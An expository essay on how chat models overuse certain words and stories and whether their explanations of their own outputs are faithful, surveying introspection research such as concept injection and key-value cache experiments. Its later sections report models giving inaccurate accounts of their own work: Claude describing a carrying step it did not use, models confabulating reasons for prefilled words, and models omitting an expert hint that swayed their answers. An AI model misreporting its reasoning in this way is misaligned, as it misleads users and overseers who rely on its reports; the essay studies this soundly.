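Juzek and Ward tested this suspicion with 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They gave the first half of each abstract to two versions of a small Llama model, Base and Instruct, and had each version continue it. Only Instruct had been trained on human feedback. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's, while "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more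 than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's continuations than in the original second halves, which people had written.

Instruct differs from Base in other ways, such as its training to follow instructions and use tools, so the comparison alone can't show that human feedback is responsible. Juzek and Ward next tested whether people like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, but one abstract in each pair used more of the words that Instruct favoured. They recruited raters from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire there. In 4,039 usable ratings, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

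Juzek and Ward think that a preference this slight can become a strong habit when training repeats it on a large scale. Their experiment supports the preference, but they did not train a model on the ratings to see whether the habit followed. They also excluded "delve" and other notorious words from the abstracts because readers had turned against them. "Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, is a problem for the theory because raters chose the richer version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained that word. They suggest that "nuanced" may have become conspicuous too, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and would need more data to confirm it.

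Whatever the cause, the first step shows how to find out which words a model overuses. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, applied the same idea to news. GPT-4.1-mini received the first half of up to 100,000 sentences in each language and continued them. Juzek then compared short stretches of its text with what the journalists had written, using a score that is essentially

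*log (share of model continuations containing the word ÷ share of human continuations containing it)*

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists', more than 300 times as many. The model and the journalists continued the same openings, so the openings cannot explain the difference. The model also overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. When a model writes that the lake ice "emphasizes" the narrator's guilt, it may therefore be using the verb out of habit, even if the point about guilt is a good one.

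A model's word use should be compared with human writing in the same genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted the rhetorical figure "not X but Y" and its variants in texts by people and by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used it about twice as often as people did, with 33.5 instances per 10,000 words against 14.9. In informal answers to questions, they used it far less, at 1.3 against 8.2. Both results are tentative, because neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested. They are still a reason to compare a model's use of "unreliable" with literary criticism rather than with English in general. Boggia also found that, in Italian, a one-line instruction cut use of the figure by between half and nearly three-quarters, so a prompt can partly hide a trained habit.

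### Elias and the lighthouse

Models can reuse the same words even when they have no text to respond to. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story in five slightly different ways, such as "Tell me a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of just 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent English novels.

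The models shared some of these words much more evenly than others, as the rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models wrote about lighthouses, but each of the three names was most common in a different one, and Claude seldom used any of them. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that Daniel May, a software engineer, got similar stories about lighthouses and clockmakers from two other companies' models, Grok and DeepSeek.

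Hamilton and Mimno could check whether OLMo 3 was trained on many stories about lighthouses, because its developer publishes the training data. The 11 words were rare in the web text that made up most of that data. Among the 78,958 stories in the later stages of training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, only 3,053 contained any of the words. The share of stories containing them was 3.0 percent in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 percent in data that records which of two responses is better, and 10.9 percent in reinforcement learning.

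Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, leaving the harmless lighthouse keeper. They did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories, so the cause is still unconfirmed. They did establish that a word's frequency in the training data can be a very poor guide to how often a model will use it. A model could call narrators unreliable far more often than critics do, even if critics wrote all the examples it learned from.

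Banning a word may not remove the habit behind it. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average. When the researchers banned the most overused names, the models began to repeat new ones, many of which are not names that real people have. Similarly, a model told not to write "unreliable" may use "untrustworthy" for the same stories, which would reveal little about why either word appeared.

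### What one "unreliable" is worth

How much a habit affects the evidence depends on how often the model uses the word when it doesn't apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "unreliable" in its readings of 80 percent of stories with an unreliable narrator and 40 percent of stories without one. The *likelihood ratio* is then 80/40, or 2.

Suppose also that 30 percent of the first-person stories in a collection have unreliable narrators. Before reading the model's account of one of them, a user should put the odds that its narrator is unreliable at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If the model calls the narrator unreliable, the odds double to about 0.86, which is a probability of about 46 percent, so the narrator is still slightly more likely to be reliable.

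When a model uses a word habitually, the word's absence can be more informative than its presence. This model leaves out "unreliable" for 20 percent of the stories where it applies and 60 percent of those where it doesn't. Leaving it out therefore divides the odds that it applies by three, which lowers the probability from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. With Julian's secret identity, a mention was more informative than an omission, because a model would rarely guess that Julian is Elizabeth, whereas it may call almost anyone unreliable.

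Real rates would have to come from stories that people have already sorted. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* uses a dataset of 817 labelled texts, 499 of them excerpts from fiction. It follows the critic Wayne Booth in calling narrators unreliable when they are mistaken about events or about themselves, and it excludes narrators who mislead on purpose. If the enslaved scholar in "The Distaff Texts" is deceiving whoever might intercept his letters, that deception doesn't make him unreliable by this definition. A critic with a broader definition would calculate different rates from the same readings.

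### When several models agree

A user who distrusts one model may ask five. If all five have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, each answer of "unreliable" doubles the odds. Five such answers multiply the odds by 32, which raises the probability from 30 percent to about 93 percent.

But suppose the five models share one habit, so that whenever one writes "unreliable" about a story, the others do too. All five would then use the word for 80 percent of the stories where it applies and 40 percent of those where it doesn't, just as one model would. The other four answers would add no evidence, so the likelihood ratio would still be 2 and the probability still 46 percent.

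Real models would fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small amount of shared habit weakens the evidence. Five independent models would all raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of stories (0.4^5). If the models instead all follow the same habit on a random tenth of the stories, and are independent on the rest, most of their unanimous mistakes come from that tenth. The likelihood ratio drops from 32 to about 7.6, and the probability from 93 percent to 77. If they share the habit on half of the stories, the probability drops to 54 percent.

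The lighthouses show that models can agree without any evidence, since nothing in "Tell me a story" calls for a lighthouse. Models from different companies can resemble one another for several reasons. Hamilton and Mimno found their 11 words in preference data that they think all current models have probably used. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that human raters tend to prefer familiar text, which pushes models towards typical answers. They also note that panels of models converge on open-ended questions.

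The same caution applies to repeated answers from one model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work in which, after training on preferences, repeated answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in a truthfulness test. Ten runs can show that a model consistently calls a narrator unreliable, but a strong habit would produce the same consistency.

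Agreement between models is some evidence, but how much depends on the word. If the four models in the table agreed about lighthouses, that would count for little as independent evidence. It would be more surprising if Claude and Gemini both named a character Elias, because Claude hardly ever uses the name without a reason.

To measure the overlap for "unreliable", a user could give the same five models a set of stories whose narrators are plainly reliable and count how often all five use the word. At the rates in the example, they would all use it for about 1 percent of the stories if they were independent, and for 40 percent if they shared one habit. The user would also need to measure how often all five use the word for stories with unreliable narrators. Dividing this second rate by the first gives the likelihood ratio for a unanimous verdict, without assuming that the models are independent.

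## How a model produces an answer to "why did you use that word?"

When a user asks why the model wrote "unreliable", the model has already processed the story and produced the word. It generates the explanation in a separate computation, so the explanation can reflect how the model produced the word only if something connects the two computations.

The sampler drew "unreliable", which had a probability of 40 percent, and the model wrote the rest of its reading with that word in its input. When the user asked why it had used the word, the chat program added the question to the end of the transcript and ran the model again. Every token of the answer, "because he contradicts himself in the third paragraph", therefore came from a new forward pass, run after the word had been chosen.

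The sampler also draws the tokens of the explanation, so a second attempt might cite the brother's death instead of the contradiction. Both could be partial causes, but the original choice doesn't change when the user asks again. The question also presupposes a reason, and people who answer such questions nearly always give one, so a model trained on their writing is unlikely to reply that the sampler happened to pick the word.

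A different model can follow the same procedure. If a user switches models during a conversation, as many chat services allow, the new model would explain in the first person a word that the previous model chose. Its answer might be just as convincing, so the important question is whether the original model has any information that the new one lacks.

### What later passes can use

Chat models run on a type of network called a *transformer*. In each layer, and for each token, a transformer computes a *key* and a *value*, which are lists of numbers that later tokens can draw on. A later token has a *query*, another list of numbers, and the match between the query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value it receives. Leaving out a scaling constant,

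*weight on token j = exp(query · key of j) ÷ sum of exp(query · key of i) over every token i so far*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose that, as the model writes its explanation, a query scores 3 against the boots on the ice, 1 against the "is" before "unreliable", and 0 against one other token. If these were the only tokens, they would get 84, 11 and 4 percent of the weight. Real models make many of these lookups in every layer, over all the tokens in the conversation.

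The stored keys and values form the *key-value cache*. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that caching only saves work. If the operator deletes the cache and runs the same model over the transcript again, the model computes the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. Later text can't change them, because each token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones. So the user's question can affect what the model looks up, but not what it stored while choosing "unreliable".

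The model computed the probabilities for that choice in the pass at "is", the last token before the word. An explanation that draws on the original choice would therefore need information from the keys and values at "is", or from the earlier keys and values that influenced that pass.

The words of the story also reach later passes through the cache, so rereading the text and consulting an earlier state use the same mechanism but can provide different information. Anyone with the transcript, including a replacement model, can find out that the man wore boots on the ice. But the transcript doesn't show whether the contradiction raised the probability of "unreliable". Any trace of that would have to be in the original model's internal states.

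The cache can also store conclusions. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studied prompts containing a policy rule and a fact that determined the correct action, such as an order's status. The models worked out the action during prefill, the initial processing of the prompt, and stored it in the keys and values of later tokens. If models process stories similarly, a model could have stored something like "this conflicts with the first paragraph" before it began writing about the story.

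The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also connect its explanation to the original word. If they led the model to call the narrator "unreliable" because of a contradiction, they may lead it to make the same link when the user asks. The model could then explain its choice better than a replacement would, without consulting anything it had stored. But it would effectively be judging the narrator a second time, and that judgement would be a poor guide to the first if the original word had been a fluke.

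### What later passes cannot use

The sampler draws each word outside the network. The transcript contains "unreliable" but doesn't show that it had a 40 percent chance or that "haunted" was the next most likely word. Earlier internal states might indicate whether a word was likely, but they can't show why the sampler picked it over the alternatives, because the model computed them before the draw.

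Some of the network's own work is also lost. After the last layer looks up earlier tokens, the rest of its computation goes into the probabilities for the next token, and no later pass can look up the result. A later pass can retrieve information from the other late layers, but only in layers at least as late. If the model settled on "unreliable" four-fifths of the way through its layers, a later pass can't retrieve that result until it is also four-fifths of the way through, which leaves few layers to put it into words. The model can get such a result back to the first layer only by writing it out as text.

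The model's weights also don't record which training examples or rewards shaped them, so a model that calls an oven a goblin can't look up the reward behind the habit.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a self-explanation is just more output. When a user asks a model to explain something it wrote, the model runs again and predicts a suitable text. A genuine explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the original output, and a model without access to that information can't give one. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the request may change the answer but still doesn't ground the explanation in the mechanism.

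Sarkar thinks that even "post-hoc rationalisation" implies too much introspection and proposes "exoplanation" for an explanation that comes from outside the process it describes. The danger is that people rely on exoplanations as if they came from inside that process. For example, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

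Sarkar still considers exoplanations useful for thinking about an answer. Chatbots could first state that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against what they wrote.

A chatbot has no memory beyond the transcript, and programs often have to send the model the entire conversation with each new message. Other sceptics cite this as a reason to doubt explanations, but it doesn't rule out access to the states behind an earlier word, because the same model recomputes the same states from the same transcript. A better argument is that ordinary training rewards explanations that people like, and people can't compare an explanation with the activations. A model could therefore have access to useful information without ever learning to report it.

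Sarkar's conclusion depends on the premise that the model can't draw on the information behind its output. This is reasonable for the training history but too strong for activations, because some of them influence later passes through the cache. The architecture therefore doesn't make a faithful explanation impossible, and whether models give one has to be tested by experiment.

*How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* argues that a model can use an earlier state to report that it meant to write a word and still confabulate the reason. The argument draws on an experiment in which a researcher planted a concept in Claude's activations. If it is right, "Did you mean to write 'unreliable'?" might get a more trustworthy answer than "Why did you write it?"

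### Testing whether a report depends on the cache

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested the cache directly with four open-weight models. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a factual question, such as "What is the capital of France?" After it answered, they asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Models answered "Paris" both when the document was "The capital of France is Paris" and when it was a sentence about snow on the hills, but they attributed the answer to the document in the first case and to their own knowledge in the second.

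The researchers edited the cache after the model answered but before they asked about the answer's source. Removing or replacing the stored document never changed the model's report, although models given a replacement could quote it correctly. The researchers then copied the stored states for the original question and answer from one run into another, choosing runs in which both were worded identically. In every case, the report matched the run that the copied states came from. For example, a model given only the sentence about snow now named the document as its source.

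Neither the wording of the question and answer nor the recipient's document had changed, so rereading the visible text can't explain this result. The report depended on states the model had computed before anyone asked about the source.

The report may still be unfaithful, because the stored state may indicate that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model used it. A model could have answered "Paris" from its own knowledge and still credited the document because of what was in the cache. Some evidence connects the state to the actual source. On the two smaller models, the researchers found a pattern in the stored values that changed the report when they added or subtracted it. Applying the same pattern while the model was answering switched the source of the answer, for instance from the document's "Tokyo" to the correct "Paris", in 51 to 85 percent of cases. But the experiments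 covered only runs where the model had first given the expected answer and report, and they tested only a choice between two labels, which is much less open-ended than explaining why a narrator seems unreliable.

Evidence for open-ended explanations is weaker. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. When asked why, they mentioned the expert in only 0.4, 1.8 and 6.4 percent of their explanations, although the sentence was still in the transcript.

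A model that doesn't mention the expert may still have used the expert's opinion to produce its explanation, so Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models. In one test, transplanting internal states from the original decision shifted a measure of the explanation by 0.194. States from a run in which the expert had named a different answer shifted it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said. In another test, a pattern that accurately identified the expert's choice seemed to influence one model's explanation. But a pattern found using scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

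A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the result is hard to interpret because the edits being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the tests did not establish access, but they did not rule it out either. The main test changed one pattern at one token in one layer, so it may have missed information stored elsewhere. Afendulev and colleagues, by contrast, transplanted the question and answer states in every layer.

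### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a clear case for comparing a model's explanation with its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from *features*, components that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6, and then identified which features contributed to the answer.

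The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature that worked like an entry in a memorised addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

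The same addition-table feature also turned up in unexpected places, including a list of academic citations. There the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared, which it could get by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to addition and doesn't merely respond to it.

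They then asked the model for the sum in a chat. It answered "95", and they asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. When they traced the "95" in this chat, they found the same kinds of features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

The model's explanation is partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But the traced computation had no carrying step, and the model made a rough estimate instead of adding the tens column. The explanation gives a correct method for addition, but it doesn't faithfully describe how the model found the answer.

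Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations but develops its internal method of adding separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary for general readers, suggests the same and notes that the model gets no hints from people about how to add "in its head".

The case shows that a model can answer correctly and then wrongly describe how it got the answer, even when the answer is a single token and the user asks about it right away. Someone who had never seen the model's computation could have written the same account of carrying the one.

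One sum can't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces covered just part of the computation. The copy also took the original model's attention patterns as given, so it didn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. If the untraced part includes a carrying step, the model's explanation is more accurate than it appears, but nothing in the results suggests that it does.

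Other models seem to add in ways that people don't. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations. *How I stopped being sure* reports that newer Claude models still describe carrying the one, but their descriptions can't show whether they add the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

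The case also doesn't show why the explanation was wrong, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced "95" but not how it produced the words "carried the 1". Information about the two paths may never have reached the part of the computation that produced the explanation, or it may have reached it and the model still gave the familiar schoolbook account. The question "How did you get that?" was also ambiguous. It can be a request to show that the answer is correct, and the schoolbook method does this better than a description of two parallel paths.

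Explaining a word may be easier than explaining a sum. People have written very little about adding by combining a rough total with a last digit, but critics often call a narrator unreliable because he contradicts himself. If the contradiction also led the model to write "unreliable", the model could explain its choice faithfully by imitating critics, even if it had no access to how it made that choice.

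## Experiments on whether models can consult their earlier internal states

A model can explain "unreliable" correctly just by imitating critics, so researchers get better evidence of whether it can consult its internal states by changing those states and leaving the visible text alone, as Afendulev and colleagues did with the cache. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used this approach on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1.

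### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the one fails here.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may say so only because training taught it to.
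- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the model and doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that works out from its own odd replies that someone has manipulated it has only read the transcript, as anyone could.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before or while it describes it. Suppose a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because of the push. The description would be correct, but the model would have recognised nothing before it wrote the word.

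A report shows *introspective access* if it is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, and internal, meaning that this dependence does not come from rereading the visible text. The explanation "Because he contradicts himself in the third paragraph" would meet that standard only if the model would have given a different reason had something else, such as the brother's death, made the word "unreliable" likely. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for it.

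### The word "bread"

Lindsey's method is *concept injection*. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about 100 other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in one layer while it processed some unrelated text:

*new activations = original activations + strength × concept pattern*

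Lindsey ran the experiment that bears most directly on explaining a word. He showed models an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly, and asked what word they thought about when they read it. He then wrote the answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". Text that someone else places in the model's turn is called a *prefill*. When he asked whether they had meant to say that word or said it by accident, the models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

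Lindsey kept the sentence, the word and the question the same as before, but injected the concept of bread while Claude Opus 4.1 processed the sentence. The model accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. It seemed to recognise that the reason was bizarre and backed away from it. In another example, the invented reason was plausible enough for the model to assert it confidently.

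Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model disowned the word. He compared trials without an injection, trials in which he injected the concept of the prefilled word, and trials in which he injected a different concept. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often, but only within a certain range of layers. The effect was largest slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting a different concept had no similar effect, nor did injecting the matching concept during the follow-up question, after the word had appeared. Among the Claude models, Opus 4 and 4.1 changed their answers the most, and many of the others did so to some extent.

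This is good evidence that the model had access to its earlier internal states. If it had only reread the sentence and the word, its answer should not have changed, so the answer must have depended on states the model computed before the word appeared.

The same experiment can also induce a false account. Lindsey had written "bread", but the model now claimed to have meant it and gave a false reason for using it. The model's usual denial was true. Consulting the altered states made its answer inaccurate, even though the answer was grounded and internal.

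It is less clear what the model consulted. The injected states may have worked like a plan to say "bread", or they may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word looked like a sensible answer. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the text and checking a stored intention. The injection probably didn't just replace the sentence with one about bread, because in a related test with the same kind of sentences, Opus 4.1 could both name a word related to the injected concept and copy the sentence exactly when the injection was neither too weak nor too strong.

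A similar mistake seems possible in an ordinary conversation about a story, where nobody injects concepts. If a user switches models after the reading, the new model computes its own states from the transcript. If those states also favour "unreliable", the new model might say that it meant the word, although the first model wrote it. Its answer would show that the word fitted its own processing of the story, not that it knew why the first model chose the word.

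### When the model makes the comparison

In a follow-up study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) investigated when a model decides whether a word was its own. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They had started the answer with "Haggis is". Across five subjects, including foods, sports and chemical elements, the model assigned "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

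They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for chemical elements. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, the same kind of replacement could make it claim that someone had prefilled its answer. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, though in some it depended on when they made the replacement.

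The replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to judge it. So the model compared the answer with its earlier states only when it had to give a verdict, not while it was writing. If explanations work similarly, a model asked about "unreliable" has no stored reason to retrieve and has to construct one when asked, though it may use stored states to do so.

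However, the replaced keys and values were also the model's only record of the user's question. After the replacement, rereading the request would turn up a question about haggis followed by an answer about haggis, with no sign of a prefill. The experiment therefore can't distinguish consulting a stored plan from rereading the question. The bread experiment is stronger on this point because the visible text hadn't changed.

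Models often fail to detect prefills when researchers haven't altered their activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of prefills that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms.

### Asking a model whether it notices an injection

Lindsey also told models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He counted a response as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

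With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. None of the models Anthropic released claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, so a correct report raises the odds that there was an injection at least six- or sevenfold. The absence of a correct report is very weak evidence against an injection, because about 80 percent of injections didn't produce one.

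An injection might push a model towards saying "yes", so Lindsey also asked questions whose answer is obviously "no", such as "Are you a human?" The injections did not produce more "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this gave it an opportunity to talk about the injected concept. Lindsey therefore invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials.

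The failures show that an injected concept can influence an output without the model reporting it. When the concept of the ocean was injected, the model once responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In the terms used earlier, the model had encoded and used the concept but denied it. In another case, the model wrote "amphitheaters" midway through a sentence denying any injection, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. It seems to have learned about its state by reading its own output, which the third criterion excludes.

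Models did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment first. He asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model was aware of the concept. Users who ask about "unreliable" don't normally explain to the model how it could consult its activations, so this version of the experiment is closer to their situation than the one with the explanation.

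Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so the test could misrepresent what they can do in more natural situations. He also used only a few prompts, and a pattern he labelled "bread" may have had other meanings for the model.

### Replications in other models

Other researchers have found similar abilities in models whose weights anyone can download. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts, and also studied Qwen3-235B and OLMo 3.1 32B. With the standard prompt, Gemma and Qwen detected some of the injected concepts and never reported one when none had been injected.

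The ability depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to continue text. Before that later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of training, so Macar and colleagues could find out when its false alarms stopped. Training on sample responses was not enough. OLMo detected injections with almost no false alarms only after it had learned from pairs of better and worse responses. When Macar and colleagues repeated the training on pairs, the pairs did not need to cover any particular subject.

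That partly answers the argument that ordinary training rewards explanations people like and so never teaches a model to report its states. These response pairs weren't designed to teach models about injections, but the ability appeared anyway. The ability could still be a by-product that has little to do with how models explain their own words.

Training can hide the ability too. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusal from Gemma, it detected 63.8 percent of injections at a moderate strength, up from 10.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model that says it cannot know why it used a word may therefore be repeating a denial it learned in training.

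### Detecting something without knowing what

To explain "unreliable", a model needs something like the ability to name an injected concept, not just notice the injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can notice an injection but can't name its content. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6 to 53.9 percent of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

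Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 percent. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should at least have resembled the injected concept. Instead, they named common, concrete and pleasant things.

Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

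- Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word in the model's turn before the question, so that it had already "said" bread. Correct identifications increased more than detections did.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less in the middle and later layers.
- They measured how far into Qwen's response each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took between about 15 and 43, depending on the layer.

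They conclude that the model detects a disturbance and guesses its content, and that the guess is right mainly when the continuing injection pushes the model towards the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a made-up explanation follows a real signal.

Even the detections need controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. At layer 30 with a strong injection, it claimed on 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed on 16.3 percent of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where Qwen distinguished itself from other models, it said "yes" more often when asked about an injection into itself than when asked any of these control questions, so a bias toward "yes" doesn't fully explain its detections there.

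*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that some content from earlier internal states survives. Its test is also closer to asking a model about an earlier word. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, which had fixed wording. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so any effect on the answer had to come through the key-value cache.

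When researchers simply asked the model whether they had injected a concept, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 percent. When they also gave the model a document explaining how it could access earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). It almost always identified programming but never cats or bread.

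The researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the network by converting its activations into word probabilities. The last few layers weakened the signal, so less of it reached the model's actual output. Lederman and Mahowald object that the cached injection could make the concept's name more likely without the model recognising anything about its own state. The results don't rule that out, because a model choosing from a list may just favour one of the items.

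The prompt's effect was also hard to predict. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Vague wording with meaningless filler text worked better for Qwen than the accurate explanation. So a poor answer to one version of "why did you write that?" doesn't show that the model has no access to the reason.

If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model might detect that "unreliable" was an odd choice but still guess at the reason. It would probably guess whatever reason critics mention most. In literary criticism, "he contradicts himself" may be the default guess, as "apple" was in the experiments.

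### Anomalies in the text and in the activations

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether detecting an injection is introspection. A model might only be detecting that something about the trial is abnormal, as it might with a strange prompt. To test this, they added trials in which they wrote instructions such as "You are obsessed with X" into the prompt instead of altering the activations.

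When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", they often labelled the strange instructions as injected thoughts. They could have chosen that label because it was the closest one available, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, a change to the text. Llama then performed near chance, and Gemma mostly reported no intervention. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported any intervention and also couldn't tell injected thoughts from changes to the text. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because it requires access to activations.

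In Lindsey's experiment the text was the same with and without the injection, so this result doesn't mean that the models inferred the injection from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment establishes a dependence on internal states, but they argue that the model doesn't seem to distinguish a disturbance in its activations from one in its input. Similarly, someone who says they feel dizzy might be reporting something real without being able to tell whether the cause is a fever or the movement of a boat.

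In another kind of experiment, it is a serious problem that models can infer the answer from the text. Ji-An and colleagues showed models example sentences with labels derived from the models' own activations, then asked for the label of a new sentence. Success could suggest access to the activations, but one set of labels came from a pattern that separated moral from immoral actions, so a model could also do well by judging the morality of the sentence. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the moral judgments before deriving the pattern, the accuracy of two Llama models fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. For another set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the models.

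### What counts as introspection

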